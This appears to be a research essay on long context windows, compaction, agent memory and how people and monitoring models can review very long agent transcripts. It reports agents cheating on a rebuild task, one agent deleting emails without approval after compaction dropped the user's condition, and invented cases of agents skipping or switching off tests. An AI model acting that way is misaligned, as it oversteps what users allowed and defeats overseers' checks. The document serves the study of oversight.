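A few smaller companies have gone past a million tokens. On 2 December 2026 the start-up Subquadratic released SubQ Savant, a reasoning model with a four-million-token window. Subquadratic's *Introducing SubQ Savant, an Ultra-Long Context Reasoning Model* (2026) describes a form of sparse attention in which even the computation for the selection step grows only in proportion to the length of the text, unlike in DeepSeek's indexer. The company calculates that an attention layer using this method needs 575 times less computation than full attention to read four million tokens, and 23 times less for 128,000.

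Savant's speed fits that description. It takes 10.3 seconds to begin answering a million-token input and 45 seconds for a four-million-token one. Four times the text takes 4.4 times as long, whereas it would take 16 times as long if the time grew purely quadratically.

On RULER, Savant scores 92.6% at four million tokens. That is above the test's pass mark of 85.6%, at a length 31 times as great as the 128,000 tokens at which many advertised windows stood in 2024. Subquadratic also compared the model with mid-sized and small models from the large developers:

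| Test | Savant | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Claude Haiku 5.5 | Gemini 4 Hydrogen | GPT-6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AA-LCR (questions on sets of documents) | 84.5 | 82.2 | 81.8 | 72.3 | 84.2 |
| Fin-RATE (financial tasks for agents) | 52.2 | 64.8 | 52.5 | 59.6 | 46.4 |
| DeepSWE (software tasks for agents) | 66.4 | 71.0 | 59.9 | – | 66.6 |
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | 92.4 | 95.6 | 89.6 | 96.8 | 90.5 |

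Savant leads only on AA-LCR, by 0.3 points, and the average document set in that test would fill about a fortieth of its window. The model also scores 68% on LongBench v2, about ten points more than the best model in the original study, but that test mixes fairly short texts with very long ones. RULER is thus the only result at the full four million tokens, and its tasks are artificial. Savant shows that a company can sell a four-million-token window with fast responses and good retrieval, but it is still unclear how well the model reasons at that length.

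The longest window any of these companies advertises is ten million tokens. In July 2026 the start-up Refiant launched a group of models called Protea, and the largest has a window of that size, according to SiliconANGLE's *Refiant goes where rivals only promised with a 10 million-token AI model* (2026).

Mirendil, which builds tools for AI research, announced Fern 0.1 in late October, a model that also has a window of ten million tokens. Mirendil (2026) calls this "enough for days of an agent's work". The company says that one researcher, working with agents, trained the underlying model from scratch in three and a half months with less than $10 million of computing. If so, building a model with a very long window no longer requires a budget like Google's.

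*Mirendil 推出首款大模型 Fern 0.1，支持千万级上下文专注智能体开发*, a report by 杨 (2026) on the Chinese news site DoNews, equates ten million tokens with nearly 500,000 lines of code, or with between a few dozen and more than a hundred complete agent runs. This range is consistent with CompanyBench, where about 80 runs of average length would fit in ten million tokens. Mirendil lists the review of complete agent runs among Fern's intended uses, so Fern is one of the few models whose makers have monitoring in mind.

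Mirendil says it has used RULER to confirm that the long window basically works, and it has promised fuller results. Customers couldn't yet check this in mid-November, when EconoTimes' *Mirendil Raises $1 Billion to Broaden Access to AI Research Tools* (2026) reported that access to Fern was still "coming soon". As with Llama 4 Scout, which advertised the same length, the size of Fern's window doesn't indicate how well the model would review a hundred runs at once.

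## 2025 and 2026: Memory that outlasts the window

An agent can keep working after its context window fills because the harness can change what the window holds before each call to the model. MemGPT, which Packer and colleagues published in 2023, was an early design of this kind. *Memory Matters, but Retrieval Is Not Enough* (Waseem, Shuvo and colleagues, 2026) describes it as "virtual context management", which moves information between the window and outside storage. The idea comes from operating systems, which let programs use more memory than a computer's chips hold by keeping some of the data on disk and fetching it when a program asks for it.

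Current products split this work among several mechanisms, and a long run may use all of them.

### Compaction

Anthropic's *Compaction* describes how the company's servers summarize long conversations. When the input passes a set length, 150,000 tokens by default, the model writes a summary of the conversation. The service stores the summary in a marked block and from then on drops every message before that block. The default instruction is to include "anything that would be helpful, including the state, next steps, learnings etc." and doesn't mention the user's rules. Rules in the system prompt stay because it isn't one of the messages, but a rule in the user's first message is lost unless the summary repeats it.

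Developers disagree about when to compact. Anthropic's default trigger is 15% of a million-token window, and *Slipstream* (2026) reports that agent systems usually compact well before the window is full to avoid context rot. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) puts the usual trigger at 90 to 95% of the window.

An Anthropic tutorial shows how compaction can lose details. In *Automatic context compaction*, Navid (2025) has an agent process five customer support tickets and compact its context whenever the input passes 5,000 tokens, a limit set low for the demonstration. The first summary includes the first customer's invalid tracking number, 1Z856942470332, but the second records only that the customer reported an invalid number. The first summary also records what the agent's draft reply to the second ticket offered the customer, including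 to pass on a new address. The second summary omits these offers, so they are no longer in the agent's window by the last ticket.

Anthropic's summaries are readable, but OpenAI's service returns an encrypted item that the company calls "opaque and not intended to be human-interpretable". In OpenAI's sample output, the user's request for a landing page appears in plain text, followed by a string of encrypted characters. xAI, which makes the Grok models, also shrinks earlier messages into a single opaque item, according to *Context Compaction* (2026), Tech Dev Notes' copy of xAI's documentation.

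### Clearing old tool results

A harness can also delete material without summarising it. Anthropic introduced this as "context editing" in September 2025. According to Anthropic's *Context editing*, clearing starts by default when the input passes 100,000 tokens. The service then replaces the oldest tool results with placeholders and keeps the three most recent. The agent's own requests stay in place, so the context still shows that the agent searched the server logs an hour ago, but not what the search found.

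The deletion affects only what the model receives. The developer's application still has the full history, and the service reports how many results and tokens it cleared. Salle and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that clearing alone improved performance by 29% on an internal test of search agents.

### Notes in files

Neither of these mechanisms carries anything into a new session, but an agent can do so by writing files. Anthropic's *Memory tool* gives the model a directory called /memories and adds system prompt instructions to check it before doing anything else, with a warning that the context window "might be reset at any moment". The developer's application carries out each file operation, such as creating a note or replacing a line, so it can log them all.

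Anthropic also offers to host the files in stores. According to *Using agent memory*, a session can use up to eight stores, each holding up to 10,000 notes, and several agents can share one store. When a store becomes cluttered, the developer can run a "dreaming" session, which merges scattered notes into a new store.

### Searchable stores and sub-agents

An agent with thousands of notes can't read them all at the start of each session. A searchable store compares the current question with the saved records and returns the few that match best. Mem0 saves important facts extracted from earlier exchanges, while Acontext saves descriptions of reusable skills drawn from past sessions. An important note has no effect on the agent if it never matches a query, and the store can return an outdated note if it matches well.

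Sub-agents keep material out of the main window from the start, since only their reports enter it. The main agent cannot tell from a report alone what the sub-agent left out.

### Ten million tokens through a one-million-token window

Suppose a shop asks an agent to move its billing software to a new system, and the job leaves a record of ten million tokens. The figures in this example are invented, but each step works as described above. Forty sub-agents read the old code, each using 100,000 tokens and returning a 2,000-token report. The main agent uses the other six million tokens, of which four million are tool results that the harness clears. Each time the main agent's context reaches 900,000 tokens, it compacts it into a 10,000-token summary.

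| Step | What stays in the main window | What leaves it, or never enters |
|---|---|---|
| Sub-agents read the old code | 40 reports, 80,000 tokens in all | 3.92 million tokens of files and abandoned ideas |
| The harness clears old tool results | The agent's requests, reasoning and placeholders | 4 million tokens of test output, logs and file contents |
| First compaction | A 10,000-token summary | 890,000 tokens, including the user's original message |
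| Second compaction | A new 10,000-token summary | 890,000 tokens, including the first summary |
| End of the job | The second summary and the latest 290,000 tokens | |

The model finishes with 300,000 tokens in its window, or 3% of the record. The new billing code is safe because it is on disk. The shop owner's opening message may have included a rule, such as not to touch the live customer database before Monday. The model will still have that rule only if both rounds of summarising keep it. The second summary is written from the first, so it will also lack any rule the first left out.

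Two compactions is a low count. The same harness would compact 14 times if its threshold were 150,000 tokens. Without sub-agents or clearing, all ten million tokens would pass through the window, and the harness would compact 11 times at the higher threshold and 71 times at the lower one.

### What compaction does to the task

*CompAct-Bench* measures how much compressing an agent's history harms its performance. The researchers chose 200 tasks that an agent had solved in all three attempts. They stopped one successful run of each task partway, had a model compress the history to about a tenth of its length, and let the agent continue from the compressed version. Across twelve summarising models, the agent finished 56.7% of the tasks on average. It finished 68.5% with summaries from Claude Opus 5, the best of the twelve.

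The loss depended on where the agent's progress was stored:

| Point of compaction | Search tasks solved | Coding tasks solved | Coding tasks solved with the files but no summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% of the way through | 52.9% | 64.0% | 66.7% |
| 50% | 42.6% | 72.7% | 58.1% |
| 75% | 34.6% | 86.1% | 71.9% |

A searching agent's findings exist only in its context window, so it can lose more when compaction happens later, while a coding agent has already saved much of its work in the project's files. At the earliest compaction point, a summary didn't help the coding agent.

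Among the failures, the researchers found that when a summary left out something important, the agent often repeated finished work. Other summaries presented a guess as a settled fact, and these were more common when the agent stopped early with a wrong result. Min and Chen (2026), in *Prune the Summary, Not the History*, found a similar problem in a widely used summariser. They traced 83% of failed runs to an action that carried out a specific entry in the summary, and most of those entries were not supported by anything the agent's tools had returned.

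The scores in *CompAct-Bench* probably overstate how much compression harms an agent's performance in everyday use. The benchmark cut histories to a tenth of their length, which is severe when they were often only a few thousand tokens long. It also allowed the agent only as many further steps as the original run had needed, so even with a perfect summary, an agent that took a slightly longer route failed.

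Salle and colleagues used longer and more realistic jobs, such as reproducing a machine learning paper or rebuilding a command-line program from scratch. They varied the compaction threshold from 160,000 to 380,000 tokens. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which have windows of about a million tokens, did about equally well at every threshold. GPT-5.3-Codex, which is older and has a smaller window, scored 0.38 on the paper-reproduction task at the lowest threshold and about 0.60 from 260,000 tokens upwards. None of the four alternatives they tried did better than an ordinary summary by the model itself. These results and those of Belcak and colleagues suggest that frequent compaction does little harm to a strong model's performance when it can re-read its own files.

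### What compaction does to the rules

The same experiments showed much worse results for retaining instructions. The program-rebuilding task came with three rules against cheating: don't copy the original's code, don't use the internet, and write an original implementation. The instructions for writing summaries included an explicit request for constraints that should persist, but on average the first summary omitted 0.92 of the three rules, the tenth omitted 1.93 and the thirtieth omitted 2.65.

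GPT-5.3-Codex left out 2.73 rules per summary on average, GPT-5.4 left out 1.76, and Claude Opus 4.6 left out 0.51. Part of the rise over time may come from the mix of models, because the GPT models compacted 15 to 28 times per run at the lowest threshold and probably wrote most of the late summaries.

Salle and colleagues then looked at 269 instructions that programmers gave a coding agent before a compaction, across 44 real sessions. The summaries that followed kept 81% of them. They lost 6.2% of the instructions about what to build, but 35.9% of those about how to work and 36.8% of those about what to leave alone. Unlike a feature request, an instruction such as "don't touch the login page" leaves no trace in the code.

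An agent that loses a rule won't necessarily break it. In the program-rebuilding runs, cheating began before the first compaction, so the lost rules can't have started it. *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026) describes a clearer case of a lost rule leading to a violation. A user asked an agent to suggest emails to delete and added "don't act until I tell you to". The agent complied at first. Compaction then dropped the condition and changed the task to deleting promotional and spam emails. When the user asked the agent to continue, it deleted ten emails without approval. On one of the study's test sets, at most 28.6% of such conditions survived compaction, far below the rate in the real coding sessions. The risk therefore varies with the model and the kind of instruction.

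Developers can easily fix part of this by putting lasting rules in the system prompt, or by using a setting in Anthropic's service that pauses after each summary so that the application can add the rules again. Neither method helps with a rule that the user mentions in passing and nobody marks as important.

### Memory across sessions

Tests across sessions show smaller gains than one might expect from the products' descriptions. Waseem and colleagues used 40 shopping tasks, each with six steps in which later choices depend on earlier ones. At each step the model received the question and the task's background but not the earlier conversation, so it could recover what it had learned only through the memory system, which returned up to three records. They tested three memory systems and a version with no memory on three models, repeating each task three times per combination, for 1,440 task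 runs.

Without memory, the models passed 23.8% of the steps. Mem0 raised this to 31.6% and another product, Hindsight, to 31.1%. That is an improvement from about 1.4 steps out of six to 1.9, and almost no run passed all six. Acontext returned the most records, but its records overlapped least with the answers and its gain was too small to be reliable. GPT-5.5 benefited most from memory and Gemini 3.5 Flash didn't reliably benefit at all. (An older model, GPT-4o-mini, graded the answers without human checks, so the differences are more informative than the absolute scores.)

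Poor memory is unlikely to be the only reason for the low scores. Zhan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *MemoryLake on MemoryArena*, ran tasks from the same collection with three memory systems and a long-context control. The control fully completed one of 150 shopping tasks, and the memory systems fully completed none. No set-up fully completed a travel-planning task. The study used a small model, GPT-5 mini, and the researchers sell one of the memory systems, though they had no commercial reason to report that it fully completed no shopping tasks.

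Agents can also trust old information too much. *Momento* (Merin, Anugraha and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 161 service tasks, such as bookings and orders, that depend on earlier sessions with the same customer. The best of five fairly small models, Gemma 4 31B, solved 78.3% of the tasks at least once in three attempts but only 47.8% all three times. The most common error was failing to look something up. The models tended to assume that what they knew from an earlier session, such as a customer's membership status, was still true.

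### Billions of tokens in one thread

Users of the newest models describe much better results. In September 2026, Latent Space, a publication for AI engineers, reported on its early access to GPT-6 Astra. Its writers had used more than 20 billion tokens on projects that included training a game-playing AI and building a partial replacement for GitHub. They found that the model could direct sub-agents and "keep coherence over billions of tokens of a single agent thread".

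This account describes experience rather than a controlled test. It doesn't define coherence or count the times the agent lost track, and OpenAI had given the writers generous free use. At the 33 tokens per second that Latent Space measured, one agent would need almost a year to write a billion tokens, so most of the billions must be context that the model reread at each call, along with the work of sub-agents. If the ratio were the same as in Suiche's operating-system run, a billion tokens processed would contain about 15 million tokens of new text, which is still 15 times the model's window. The account is therefore good evidence that an agent can stay useful through many compactions, but it doesn't show which instructions or details survived them.

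### Learning on the job

Epoch AI has argued that very long context windows could let models learn on the job without further training. A person in a new job improves over months by remembering what worked, whereas a model's weights stay fixed once it is in use. But models can learn from examples in their context, so a window that held months of experience might let them improve in a similar way.

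Epoch AI converts tokens into time by assuming a screen recording with two images per second and 250 tokens per image, or 500 tokens per second. Text needs far fewer tokens to cover the same time. Someone who reads 30,000 tokens and thinks for six hours at the speed of speech processes roughly 100,000 tokens a day.

| Window | Screen recording | Text at 100,000 tokens a day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | about half an hour | 10 days |
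| 10 million | about 6 hours | 100 days |
| 40 million | about 22 hours | a little over a year |
| 10 billion | about 8 months | about 270 years |

The eight months are continuous recording, day and night. At eight hours a day, ten billion tokens would cover almost 700 working days.

One objection is that much of what makes someone good at a job is tacit. An experienced engineer may sense that a test result looks wrong without being able to explain why, and a text summary of the engineer's year would leave that out. Epoch AI accepts that this is partly true, but replies that experience would need much less compression with a much larger window. A model could also use idle time to work through its recent experience and prepare a better version of it for later use. If text is the problem, developers could store the experience in another form, such as images or a specially trained KV cache.

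The reply is plausible, but developers have so far taken a different approach. When Epoch AI made the argument, it estimated that context windows were growing 30-fold a year, but the leading ones have since stayed at a million tokens. Anthropic's dreaming sessions resemble the idle-time idea, but they produce text notes, so the objection still applies to them. Epoch AI also points out that employers would first have to record the relevant work and give models access to it. The trained cache would also make oversight harder, because people can't read its keys and values the way they can read a text note.

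### What a complete record must contain

Suppose an agent's tests fail on Tuesday because a server is down, and the agent saves a note that the payment tests are unreliable and can be skipped. On Thursday a new session reads the note, skips the tests and releases code that charges some customers twice. The mistake was on Tuesday, but a reviewer who has only Thursday's transcript sees the agent following the note and can't tell whether it came from the user, a failed command or the agent's own guess.

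Waseem and colleagues ran into this problem in their own study. Their logs didn't preserve the full history of each record, so they could compare whole systems but couldn't say which memory had caused which answer. To trace a cause across sessions and summaries, a reviewer needs at least the following:

| Event | What to log | What developers can get now |
|---|---|---|
| The agent writes or changes a note | The text before and after, the session, and the source (a user's message, a tool result or the agent's inference) | Anthropic's hosted stores save every version and the session that wrote it; the source has to be found in that session's transcript |
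| The agent reads a note | The query, and the exact version it received | Reads of Anthropic's hosted stores appear in the transcript as tool calls |
| Compaction | The full text before, the new text after, and the model and instruction that produced it | Both texts with Anthropic; only the text before with OpenAI's and xAI's opaque items |
| The harness clears tool results | Which results, and when | Anthropic reports the number; the application keeps the results themselves |
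| A sub-agent reports back | Its whole transcript, linked to the report | Depends on the harness |

A full record of an agent's work takes little storage. Ten million tokens of English come to about 40 MB. Even with 71 compactions, the summaries would add only 7% to the record, since the text they summarize is already in it. Salle and colleagues tested a harness that saved the full history to a file before every compaction. This didn't improve the agents' results, and GPT-5.3-Codex did worse, but a reviewer would want that file. The harness could save it without telling the agent, which should avoid the drop in performance.

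Retention is a bigger problem. Anthropic always keeps the recent versions of a note that still exists, but may delete older ones after 30 days unless the developer exports them. A note that an agent has rewritten every week since spring could still shape its behaviour in December, long after its first version was deleted. Developers can also remove the content of an old version while keeping the record of who changed it and when. They need this to delete leaked passwords or personal data, but it can also remove the text a reviewer is looking for.

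OpenAI's compaction is encrypted, so a developer can't read what the model carried forward. Saving everything that went in doesn't solve this, and OpenAI's guide suggests dropping older items to keep requests small. Asking the model is a partial substitute. In one of OpenAI's examples, the user plans a trip, the service compacts the conversation, and the user then asks which city the trip is to. A reviewer could similarly ask whether a rule is still there, but would have to know which rule to ask about and trust the answer.

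Developers who need to read the compacted state can have the model write an ordinary text summary and start a fresh context from it. Navid notes that this works with any model. They may lose some performance, because OpenAI's item also carries forward reasoning that the company doesn't show its customers. But the reviewer can see all the text the agent works from after each compaction, which in the billing example is 10,000 tokens plus the system prompt.

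## 2025 and 2026: How much agents write and how much people can read

A complete record of an agent's work helps only if people or monitoring models read all of it. AI companies rarely publish how much new text their agents produce, so estimates have to start from indirect figures, such as how hard the agents' tasks are, how fast the agents write and how many tokens providers process. None of these figures measures the length of the record, although people often treat them as if they did.

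### METR's time horizon

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures a task's difficulty by how long a human expert needs to complete it. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which METR expects it to succeed half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method:

1. Skilled professionals do each task as fast as they can, and METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times. For some tasks it has no reliable times and uses estimates.
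2. METR runs the AI agent on each task six times.
3. It fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human time, and finds where the curve crosses 50%.

GPT-6 Astra can now complete tasks that take a person about a work week, and the task length that leading models can manage doubles roughly every 3.6 months, according to Faisal (2026) in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*. Faisal cites The Information's coverage of a METR post published on 20 November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, in which Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) also warn that capabilities are getting harder to measure.

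The doubling time fits the earlier measurements. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives a time horizon of about 5 hours for Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later. If a work week is 40 hours, the horizon doubled three times in the little over nine months between Opus 4.5 and GPT-6 Astra. In January 2026, Cotra had expected a horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year.

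The horizon is much less certain than its growth rate. The 95% interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, and in May METR warned that its tasks couldn't reliably measure anything above 16 hours. It has since added longer tasks. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for errors in the human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error as large as the differences between individual people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A 40-hour horizon could then be anywhere from 17 to 92 hours.

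The tasks agents can complete in real work are also much shorter than those in METR's tests. At OpenAI, agents completed 46% of research tasks of two to four hours without human help, according to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026). That is close to the 50% success rate in METR's definition, but for tasks a tenth to a twentieth as long. METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, which most research lacks. METR's task lengths may also explain some of the gap, because they are based on experts who start without knowing the project and would take longer than an insider.

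The gap is wider at higher reliability. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares internal data from OpenAI and Google with an estimate that September's best models could do 26.7-hour tasks with 80% success. His ratios imply that the companies' own figures are about 12 and 9 minutes. The 26.7 hours is an extrapolation from a general index of AI capability, not a METR measurement, so the exact ratios mean little. But if agents still need help that often, much of what they leave behind will be many short stretches of work with human corrections in between.

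### From hours of work to tokens

METR says the time horizon is not the length of time an agent can work alone. Agents typically finish the tasks they succeed at several times faster than people do. They write code faster, look up less, and often get it right on the first attempt.

The same time horizon is compatible with transcripts of very different lengths. Latent Space measured GPT-6 Astra's speed at 33 tokens per second, or about 119,000 tokens an hour. Suppose the model takes eight hours to do a task that would take a person 40. As a rough estimate, it would produce 950,000 tokens if it wrote the whole time, but 240,000 if it spent three quarters of the time waiting for tests and other programs. The results of its tool calls would add to both totals.

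Transcripts also don't grow in proportion to the time horizon. Latent Space found that GPT-6 Astra used fewer tokens than GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable, so a newer model may do a harder task with a shorter record. Reviewing work can also grow while the horizon stays the same. METR treats a thousand separate one-hour problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, but a reviewer still has a thousand transcripts to read. At the 50% horizon, half of all transcripts come from failed runs.

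Most uninterrupted stretches of agent work are still short. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic reported that the median turn in Claude Code, from a user's message until the agent stops, lasted about 45 seconds. The longest turns grew quickly, with the 99.9th percentile rising from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026. Those figures are now almost a year old and predate the models that can do a week's work.

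One person can also run several agents at once. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes researchers who use coding agents throughout the day, often in concurrent sessions. Three agents writing at GPT-6 Astra's speed for eight hours would produce 2.9 million tokens for one person to supervise. The heaviest users at OpenAI go far beyond that. Udinmwen reports that their agents cost up to $23,000 a day.

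### Why API totals overstate the new text

The largest published figures are for all the tokens a provider processes for developers. Gemini 4 Neon had processed 100 trillion tokens through Google's API by 4 December 2026, 16 days after its launch, according to EconoTimes' *Google Says Gemini 4 Neon Processed 100 Trillion API Tokens* (2026), an average of about 6 trillion a day. One customer, the search company Perplexity, recorded 157 billion on 4 December alone.

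Most of a total like this can be repetition, because agents resend their context with every call. The models wrote only about 0.5% of the tokens processed in Desai and colleagues' software projects, and about 1.5% in Suiche's operating-system run. If all of Neon's traffic had similar shares, the model would have written between 0.5 and 1.5 trillion of 100 trillion tokens.

But plenty of API traffic doesn't come from agents. For example, if an insurer has Neon summarise a million different letters, nearly all the text it sends is new to the model, but people wrote it. EconoTimes doesn't separate text that customers sent from text that Neon generated, or fresh input from cached input. The total, which also leaves out every other model, is good evidence that use is enormous but a poor guide to how much there is to review.

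A single long answer is simpler because all of it is new. An answer of a million tokens, Gemini 4's maximum, would take about eight and a half hours to write at GPT-6 Astra's speed and cost $15 at Neon's price.

### Reading a million tokens

*How many words do we read per minute?* (2019), by the psychologist Marc Brysbaert, combined many studies and found that people read English non-fiction at an average of 238 words per minute. Rounded up to 250, that is 15,000 words, or 20,000 tokens, an hour. At that rate, a million tokens (about 750,000 words) takes 50 hours to read. GPT-6 Astra writes about six times as fast as a person reads, so someone trying to read everything a single busy agent wrote would fall behind within minutes.

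| Text | Tokens | Time to read once |
|---|---|---|
| Average SWE-bench run | 8,800 | 26 minutes |
| One hour of writing by GPT-6 Astra | 119,000 | 6 hours |
| Average CompanyBench run | 122,800 | 6 hours |
| What a model writes in one of Desai and colleagues' projects, on average | 148,000 | 7 hours |
| A million-token transcript, or the longest Gemini 4 answer | 1 million | 50 hours |
| Three agents writing for eight hours | 2.9 million | 143 hours |
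| The billing-software job, the earlier invented example | 10 million | 500 hours |
| A $23,000 day of agent use | about 195 million | 9,800 hours |

The last row is a rough estimate that assumes GPT-6 Astra's public prices and the same mix of written and cached tokens as in Suiche's run. OpenAI may value its own computing differently. Even if the estimate is ten times too high, one researcher's agents would write enough in a day to keep a full-time reader busy for about half a year.

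A reading speed of 250 words per minute is too optimistic for computer code. After a study of code review at Cisco, the software company SmartBear advised reviewers to stay below about 500 lines an hour, because they miss more defects when they go faster. At ten tokens per line, a million tokens is 100,000 lines, which would take 200 hours to review at that rate. This is four times as long as it takes to read a million tokens of prose.

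Reviewers can save time by skipping repetition and skimming tool output. In an invented example, a million-token transcript contains 200,000 tokens of the agent's own reasoning and requests, 500,000 tokens of new tool results, and 300,000 tokens of files and logs that the agent had already opened. Software can hide the exact repeats. The reviewer reads the agent's own words at normal speed in 10 hours and skims the tool results at 1,000 words per minute in a little over 6. The total falls from 50 hours to about 16.

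That is a large saving, but one transcript still takes two working days to read. In *So Much to Read, So Little Time*, Rayner, Schotter and colleagues (2016) reviewed the research on speed reading and concluded that people who read much faster understand less. Skimming works well enough when readers know what to look for, but a reviewer of an agent's work often doesn't, and the important part may be one line in a test log showing that the agent switched a test off. Hiding repeated text is safer, but the software must hide only exact matches, because two versions of a file that look the same may differ by one setting.

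### A company that doubled its output

Software companies already face this problem because programmers normally check each other's work. To change a product, a programmer opens a pull request, a set of proposed changes that a colleague can comment on, approve or reject. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer asked in June 2025 for twice as many merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

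The company met its target in the tenth month. The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. By then, the company labelled about 90% of pull requests as written by AI. The median pull request also grew from 35 changed lines to 61, so developers hadn't just split the same work into smaller pieces.

Reviewers could not keep up. The company's total number of pull requests rose 3.1-fold, partly because more people were contributing, while the number of reviewers rose only 1.5-fold. The share of pull requests that any person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received an automated AI review rose from about 19% to about 84%. He and colleagues also separated reviews in which a person wrote a comment from silent approvals. Combining their percentages with the growth in volume shows what happened to the numbers:

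| For every 100 pull requests in early 2025 | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All pull requests | 100 | 310 |
| A person reviewed and commented | 39 | 65 |
| A person approved without comment | 50 | 155 |
| No person reviewed | 11 | 99 |

The published shares are rounded, so the last column adds up to slightly more than 310. People reviewed more than twice as many pull requests, but the number that no person reviewed rose about ninefold. Reviews with comments rose by about two thirds, only slightly more than the number of reviewers did. He et al. found the same pattern among individuals. The median reviewer kept writing about three reviews with comments a month, while approvals without comments roughly doubled. Careful human review seems to have grown with the number of reviewers rather than the amount of code.

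A good small change may need no comment, so a silent approval doesn't prove that the review was careless. But the changes had become larger, which makes a reduced need for discussion a less likely explanation.

The drop in human review didn't lead to a visible drop in quality. The share of pull requests that were reverts, meaning they undid an earlier change, fell slightly. Developers who submitted AI-written changes were also no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature in the same code over the following two weeks. This is the best evidence that a company can hand much of its review to machines without immediate harm, but it covers only problems that someone noticed quickly. He and colleagues point out that reverts miss many defects, security incidents and code that will be hard to maintain. The measure is weaker still for oversight, because people don't revert a change if they haven't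 seen the problem with it.

The code in a pull request is also only a small part of what the agent did. Spending on Claude Code rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month between July 2025 and April 2026, about 20-fold, while pull requests per developer rose only 1.7-fold. Spending per pull request therefore rose more than tenfold, to about $19. Spending is an imperfect measure of transcript length because it includes charges for cached text and depends on the model. Still, the work behind each change probably grew much faster than the change itself, and a reviewer who reads 61 lines of code sees none of the failed attempts or commands that led to them.

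The company was an unusually favourable case because it paid for unlimited use of AI tools and had many new code repositories, where the gains were largest. He and colleagues attribute about a 1.5-fold increase in output to each developer's own use of AI and can't say how much of the remaining increase AI caused. That uncertainty matters for claims about productivity, but reviewers had to handle the full increase whatever its cause.

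### Review in open projects and AI companies

Public software projects show a smaller and more uneven decline. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined code on GitHub from 224 organisations, including prominent AI developers. People other than the author reviewed about 80% of pull requests without traceable AI use, the same as in early 2024. For pull requests with traceable AI use, the rate was typically 8.1 percentage points lower. That gap disappeared when the researchers gave every contributor equal weight, which suggests a few very prolific contributors account for it.

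Among "fleet operators", people who run many agents, the review rate fell below 30%. Their rate was only about 50% in early 2024, before agents were in use, so some of the gap reflects who these people are. The fall since then is still consistent with people who produce more output having a smaller share of it checked. Another study of open-source projects, *On Autopilot?* (2026), found that most pull requests by people working with AI closed without any explicit review. About two thirds came from contributors who didn't own the code they were changing, and the projects approved contributions from people with little ownership faster and with less scrutiny than those from core members.

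Growth at AI companies appears to be much faster. Anthropic reported in an October 2026 securities filing, which the news site Infobae covered, that Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September. Daily code per engineer in the third quarter was more than 45 times the 2024 level. AI wrote about the same share of the changes at He and colleagues' company, but output per developer there only doubled, so the share that AI writes is a poor guide to the volume. The two growth figures measure different things, code at Anthropic and pull requests at the other company, and neither shows how useful the additional code is.

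If an Anthropic engineer contributed 100 lines a day in 2024 (an invented figure), a 45-fold increase would bring that to 4,500. At SmartBear's limit of 500 lines an hour, a colleague would need nine hours to review one engineer's daily output. Engineers at the company increasingly direct and review instead of writing code, but at that rate they couldn't review everything even if they reviewed full-time.

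AI tools already help people with this reading. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 79% of the developers surveyed used AI to understand pull requests or guide their review. Far fewer used it to decide where to look, with 25% using it to choose between changes and 13% between pull requests. The researchers found no evidence that AI review removes the difficulty of reviewing so much code, and their interviews suggest that teams adopt it because they already have too much to review. AI comments also give reviewers something new to check, and 89% of the developers surveyed said they checked whether the comments were valid.

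METR faces the same limit in its own tests. About a thousand runs should in theory take a day, but the whole process typically takes at least one to two weeks. Broken infrastructure causes some of the delay. METR also uses language models, keyword searches and manual checks to look for cheating in the runs, and several people then examine each flagged run.

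## 2025 and 2026: How people and monitors cover long transcripts

METR can have several people examine each flagged run because it has about a thousand runs to check. A company with many thousands of agent sessions a day can't do that, so it has to read only some transcripts or have a model do most of the reading.

### Random sampling

The simplest approach is to pick transcripts at random and read those in full. Suppose *k* transcripts contain a serious problem and a reviewer reads a share *s* of all transcripts. Each bad transcript stays out of the sample with probability 1 − *s*, so the chance of reading at least one of them is

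1 − (1 − *s*)^*k*.

| Share read | 1 bad transcript | 10 bad transcripts | 100 bad transcripts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 5% | 5% | 40% | 99% |
| 20% | 20% | 89% | almost 100% |

Sampling is good at finding common problems. If agents cheat in 100 of 10,000 runs, a reviewer who reads one run in twenty will almost certainly come across a case. But if only one run is disastrous, the reviewer would have to read 95% of the runs to have a 95% chance of reading that one.

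The formula also assumes that the reviewer recognises every problem. A reviewer who overlooks 30% of them has in effect read a share of 0.7*s*, which lowers the 40% in the table to 30%.

If a reviewer reads a sample of 100 from 10,000 transcripts and finds nothing wrong, up to about 300 (3%) of the 10,000 could still be bad, at 95% confidence. Reading those 100 takes about 600 hours if the transcripts are as long as the average CompanyBench run.

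Problems that span several sessions are harder still. In the earlier example of an agent that skipped payment tests on Thursday because of a note it had saved on Tuesday, the reviewer needs both transcripts. A 5% sample has a 0.25% chance of including both. Sampling whole chains of linked sessions would be better, though each chain takes longer to read.

### One transcript, read in several ways

A monitoring model can read every transcript, but the result depends on how it reads them. Take an invented transcript of 900,000 tokens, in which an agent makes charts for a company. It contains three events that matter:

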